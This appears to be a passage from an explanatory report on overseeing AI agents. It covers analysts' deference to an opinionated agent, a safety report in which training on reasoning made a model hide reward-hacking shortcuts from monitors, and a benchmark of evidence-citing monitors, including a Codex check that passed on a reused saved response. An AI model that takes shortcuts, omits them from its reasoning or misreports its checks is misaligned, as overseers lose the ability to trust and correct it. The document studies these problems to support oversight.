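Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. The trial measured deference, not how often the same people would have accepted a wrong answer. A busy analyst with no strong preference may be right to take a competent colleague's suggestion. The 86 percent is therefore not an overreliance rate, and it isn't comparable to the share of bad commands or hidden defects that people let through in other studies.

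Using the agent may even have prevented errors. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6 percent of the analyses done with AI, which took a median of 65 minutes, and in 55 percent of those done without it, which took a median of 90 minutes. However, 新智元 explains that the comparison group was 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and 55 percent of 11 is only 6 people.

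Deference can still shape a result in ways nobody intended. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the earlier choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who approved only the final recommendation would have been too late to notice most of the agent's influence.

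Unlike ordinary agents, Anthropic's agent had instructions to take sides, which probably made it more persuasive. The trial also used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third of them had no more than two years' experience. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started.

An agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. KIberblick reports that in a separate test, an agent with no assigned preferences picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many analysts use the same model, they may agree because they all followed the same agent, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

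Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. They suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Turner thinks users can already get some of this by adding it to the standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of a task. The trial tested none of these remedies, and the jury experiment gives some reason to doubt that hearing both sides makes people more careful.

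### Whether the agent's account is true

The analysts' agent was one-sided but honest. An agent's account can also be false, like the message that reported a large latte when the basket held a medium one, or it can omit the fact that matters.

Google's October 2026 safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon*, measures such omissions. One small training run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Google then looked for reward hacking, or earning a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

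During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have taken the drop in these words as progress. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

To see what this would mean for an overseer, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26 percent rise:

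| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

An overseer who relied on the reasoning would see slightly fewer shortcuts, while the number they couldn't see had quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But the run was not part of the training of any model that Google released, so 36.4 percent is not an estimate of how often Gemini 4 Argon conceals shortcuts from its users. No people took part, so the result also doesn't show how often an overseer would have been misled.

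If an agent writes in its trace that it is skipping a check, the overseer has a strong reason to intervene. But the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that the agent did the check. Training agents on users' approvals could encourage them to leave these statements out.

Cheng also points out that models differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. On a benchmark for this ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than any other current model, and Gemini models generally did better than OpenAI's. This is another reason not to treat a model's stated reasons as a record of how it decided, though a model that can control its reasoning text doesn't necessarily use that ability to hide anything.

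Asking the agent for a longer or clearer explanation won't reveal a fact it has left out. In the comparison of three views of a web agent's work, even the best view depended on what the agent had recorded. The overseer needs something that reads the agent's actions rather than its description of them.

### Monitors that show their evidence

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested software that could do this. A monitor in their sense is a language model that reads an agent's work, picks out decisions the user should verify and points to the evidence for each. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

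- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from a project's documentation. The monitor has to notice where the code depends on a choice that the remaining document doesn't specify, such as how to score an unanswered question.
- *SilentSwap* changes five behaviours in a project so that the code no longer does what the document says but still passes the existing tests. One change replaces exact matching with approximate matching.
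- *FeedbackTrace* uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision that caused it.

People have had similar problems with agents. A silent swap is much like the hidden defects that programmers missed, and an unspecified scoring rule is like the cooperative's undefined "productivity".

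Sun and colleagues gave eight models the raw record, and then an organised version of it. To make the organised version, a program groups related activities, notes how the groups are connected and links every item to its source. It does this with fixed rules and no language model, so it can't add a plausible story of its own. The monitor then reads the result and makes the judgement. Scores run from 0 to 1:

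| What the monitor had to do | Average, raw record | Average, organised record | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify requirements missing from the document | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Find the lines of code that had changed | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Explain how the behaviour had changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Identify the decision a user later objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence for it | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

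Organising the evidence helped monitors find the changed code much more than it helped them explain the change. This might suit an overseer who knows the project. They would take a long time to find the line that accepts approximate matches on their own, but once they see it next to the requirement "exact match", they can work out what is wrong without an explanation.

The best combination of model and method pointed to a correct piece of evidence in only 61 of 100 real sessions. Monitors also did worse on longer sessions, which is when a person needs them most. For three of the models, the average rate of finding evidence in the raw record fell from 67 percent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 percent in the longest third. The organised record raised the rate for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

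The benchmark tests software, and no overseer used its output to stop or correct an agent. The scores for real sessions don't show how often a monitor would raise a needless question, which largely determines whether people keep reading its messages. Two other AI models graded the answers wherever the score depended on meaning. The strongest models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were not among the eight models tested and may well do better.

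Sun and colleagues also added their monitoring method to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In each task, Codex told the user about an important problem that it had failed to report without the monitor. In one, Codex's checks of an online service passed because they had reused a saved response. The monitor found no live request in the records and reported that the connection was still unverified. As a cue, this could be "Check reused a saved response. No live request made", which takes a little over 2 seconds to read and gives the user a specific record to look at. Sun and colleagues chose the five cases as demonstrations, so the cases show what such a monitor can do but not how often it succeeds.

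A monitor's message is also an explanation from a language model, and people could over-rely on it too. A link to the evidence reduces this risk when the message is wrong, because the user can check it quickly. The link doesn't help when the monitor misses a problem and sends no message. Suppose a monitor correctly flags half of an agent's errors. In the earlier calculation, the chance of an error in an unflagged action would fall from 2 percent to about 1 percent, and a check would be worth 18 seconds instead of 36. An overseer who saw no warning would have good reason to check less, but not to stop checking.
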